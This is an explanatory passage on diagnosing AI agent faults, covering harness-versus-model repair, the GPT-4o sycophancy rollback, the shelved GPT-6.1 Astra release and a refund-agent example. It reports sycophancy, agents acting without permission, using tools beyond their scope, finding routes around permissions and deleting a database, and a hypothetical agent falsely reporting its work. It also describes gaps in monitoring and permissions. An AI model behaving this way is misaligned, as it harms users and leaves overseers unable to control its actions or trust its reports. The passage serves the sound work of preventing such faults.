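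### Changing the harness and the model together

If the fault lies in how the model and its surroundings work together, a team can adapt the model, the surroundings, or both. In *HarnessForge*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested all three options with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

In each round of HarnessForge, GPT-5.5 first reads failed runs, attributes the faults to planning, actions or memory, and writes revised versions of the harness. The system tests these on growing sets of tasks and keeps two. It then trains an adapter for each, using the successful runs from those tests as examples for the model to imitate. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B after three rounds on ToolHop (questions that require several tool calls) and SearchQA (questions that require several searches).

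| What changed | ToolHop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.0 | 34.3 |
| Model only | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| Harness only | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| Both | 52.8 | 42.0 |

Changing only the harness produced 78% of the gain from changing the harness and training the model together on ToolHop, and 61% on SearchQA. Training added a small further gain. The ToolHop percentages are consistent with a test of 195 tasks, so the gain from training there amounts to about five tasks.

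A second comparison is less favourable to repairing the surroundings. Chen and colleagues also tested five earlier methods that only search for a better harness and three that only train the model. The best training method beat the best harness search with both models and on all four groups of tasks. On tasks that use a film database, Qwen3-4B reached 45% with harness search, 64% with training and 76% with HarnessForge.

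This seems to contradict GEPA's result, but the harness searches may have been weak baselines. On SearchQA, all five scored lower than HarnessForge's starting system did before any changes. GEPA was not among them. A 4-billion-parameter model also has more to learn than a large one, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether the gains would be as large with frontier models.

A model trained for one harness can lose most of its gains in another. Zhang and colleagues measured this on API-Bank, a test of calling software functions. The final harness and final model together solved 77.2% of tasks, compared with 69.3% for the starting pair. The final model averaged only 71.1% in earlier harnesses, and the final harness averaged 71.9% with earlier models, so most of the gain depended on using the two together. A company that fine-tunes a model for its harness should therefore expect to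 train again after a major change to the harness. The researchers suggest training models on the same tasks in several harnesses so that the skills carry over.

### GPT-4o: a fault in training and in the prompt

Some faults are dispositions, meaning tendencies that appear across many tasks. An outside check stops a disposition only where somebody has placed the check.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

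The first repair was to the system prompt, outside the model. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the launch prompt "had unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found an antidote. The launch prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, an instruction that anyone could have read beforehand without expecting the behavior that followed.

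On 28 April, OpenAI also began to withdraw the update and return users to an earlier version. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company planned to change its core training techniques as well as its system prompts and guardrails.

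A better prompt could reduce the flattery within hours, and probably did. It's unclear how much of the problem came from the prompt and how much from the training, because the two repairs overlapped. A guardrail would have been a poor substitute for either repair, because flattery can affect the tone of any answer, while a payment guardrail has a specific action to block. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A written rule was not enough either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy.

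Withdrawing the update required no patch or new training. A customer can also go back to the earlier version if its provider still offers it, and this is often the quickest repair when a fault appears right after a model change.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a fault found before release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Digital Trends, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but that it was less reliable when explaining what it had done. It sometimes continued without asking for permission and used outside tools or services even where that could be unsafe.

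Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work. Training a model to persist through obstacles could plausibly also teach it to exceed its limits, but OpenAI has not established that this happened and still plans to investigate the cause. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI will continue reinforcement learning on the same base for later GPT-6 models.

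Measures outside the model could have contained part of this without its cooperation. Permissions can block a known tool, and an approval step can require approval before the agent acts. The harness can also list the completed actions from its own log, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model's account.

Three gaps would remain. Permissions cover only the routes somebody has thought of, and OpenAI's agents had already found a new one within two days of a repair that summer. Someone reading the log can confirm that a test ran, but not whether a claim such as "I checked this carefully" is true. The model would also have gone into ChatGPT and Codex, where users connect tools that OpenAI doesn't control.

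Monitoring can also be too slow. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI's upgraded monitor should flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds.

### Five questions before choosing a repair

The evidence suggests asking these questions in order:

1. **Does the fault recur across different tasks?** If it appeared once and did little harm, undo the damage, save the case as a test and wait. If it recurs, continue, but remember that a model's weakness can recur as reliably as a broken tool.
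2. **Does the fault vanish when the tool return is corrected?** Replay the run with the right data, and with the old data for comparison. If only the corrected runs succeed, repair the graph, the search or the tool.
3. **Does the fault persist across harnesses?** Run the same cases with a second harness and a second model. Shah and Kathrotia add a useful sign. If the model finds the right solution but the tool rejects its format, the harness is at fault. If every call works, the context is intact and all attempts still fail on the substance, more harness edits probably won't help.
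4. **Can a fixed rule express the fix?** "No more than 14 days after delivery" can go into code. "Don't mislead the user" can't.
5. **How bad is one miss?** This decides whether an imperfect outside repair is good enough.

Answering the third question requires testing both the old and new harness with both the old and new model, which makes four combinations. Twenty runs of each, or 80 in total, are enough if the fault is frequent enough in the chosen cases to show up in 20 runs.

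| Where the fault appears | Likely source | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| With both models, but only in the old harness | Harness | Repair the harness |
| With the old model, in both harnesses | Model | Switch models, or retrain |
| Only with the old model in the old harness | Pairing | Adapt the tool format or prompt, or change either half |
| In all four combinations | Shared data, an unclear task or a common weakness | Check the data and the task first |

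For the fifth question, suppose the model makes a certain mistake in 4% of cases and an outside check catches 95% of those. The mistake gets through in 0.2% of cases, or one in 500 (0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002). With 200 such refund requests a day, the shop pays one wrong refund of $240 every two and a half days on average. It can accept that while it looks for a better fix. If the mistake were the deletion of all customer records, one in 500 would be far too many. The shop should then remove the permission to delete, whether or not it retrains the model.

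Applied to the refund agent, the questions give these answers:

| Question | Variant A: outdated rule | Variant B: wrong limit applied | Variant C: paid twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it recur? | Yes, whenever the store returns the old rule for a late request | Yes, in perhaps 4% of late requests for opened goods | Yes, when a payment goes through but the reply is lost |
| Does correcting the tool return help? | Yes | No, the return is already right | Only in that run, since replies will get lost again |
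| Does it persist across harnesses? | Yes, if they use the same policy store | The shop has to test this | Not in a harness that uses idempotency keys |
| Can a fixed rule express the fix? | Yes, return only the rule in force | Yes, compare the dates in code | Yes, one key for each intended refund |
| How bad is one miss? | $240, but possibly 40 times in one night | $240 | $240 |
| Repair | Correct the policy store | Add the date check | Add the key |

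None of the three calls for retraining. Retraining would be a mistake in Variant A, because a model trained to distrust the policy store might also ignore it when the store is correct.

Variant B comes closest to a case for retraining. The date check stops this error, but suppose the model also confuses the conditions for exchanges, warranties and shipping costs, in both harnesses. The shop could write a check for each, but would have to maintain them all as policies changed. It should first try another model on the same cases, since switching is quicker than training. If it runs an open-weight model and no available alternative does better, it has good reason to fine-tune.

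Suppose the agent tells customers that a manager has reviewed their case when nobody has. The shop can block that sentence unless the log contains an approval, but the agent may then falsely claim that it phoned the courier or tested the headset. If this happens across tasks and harnesses, even with correct data in the context, the shop would have to keep adding blocks for new false claims, and the model's owner has to retrain it. A shop that rents the model can report the problem, switch to a different model, and let the agent send only messages that the shop's software has filled in from the log.
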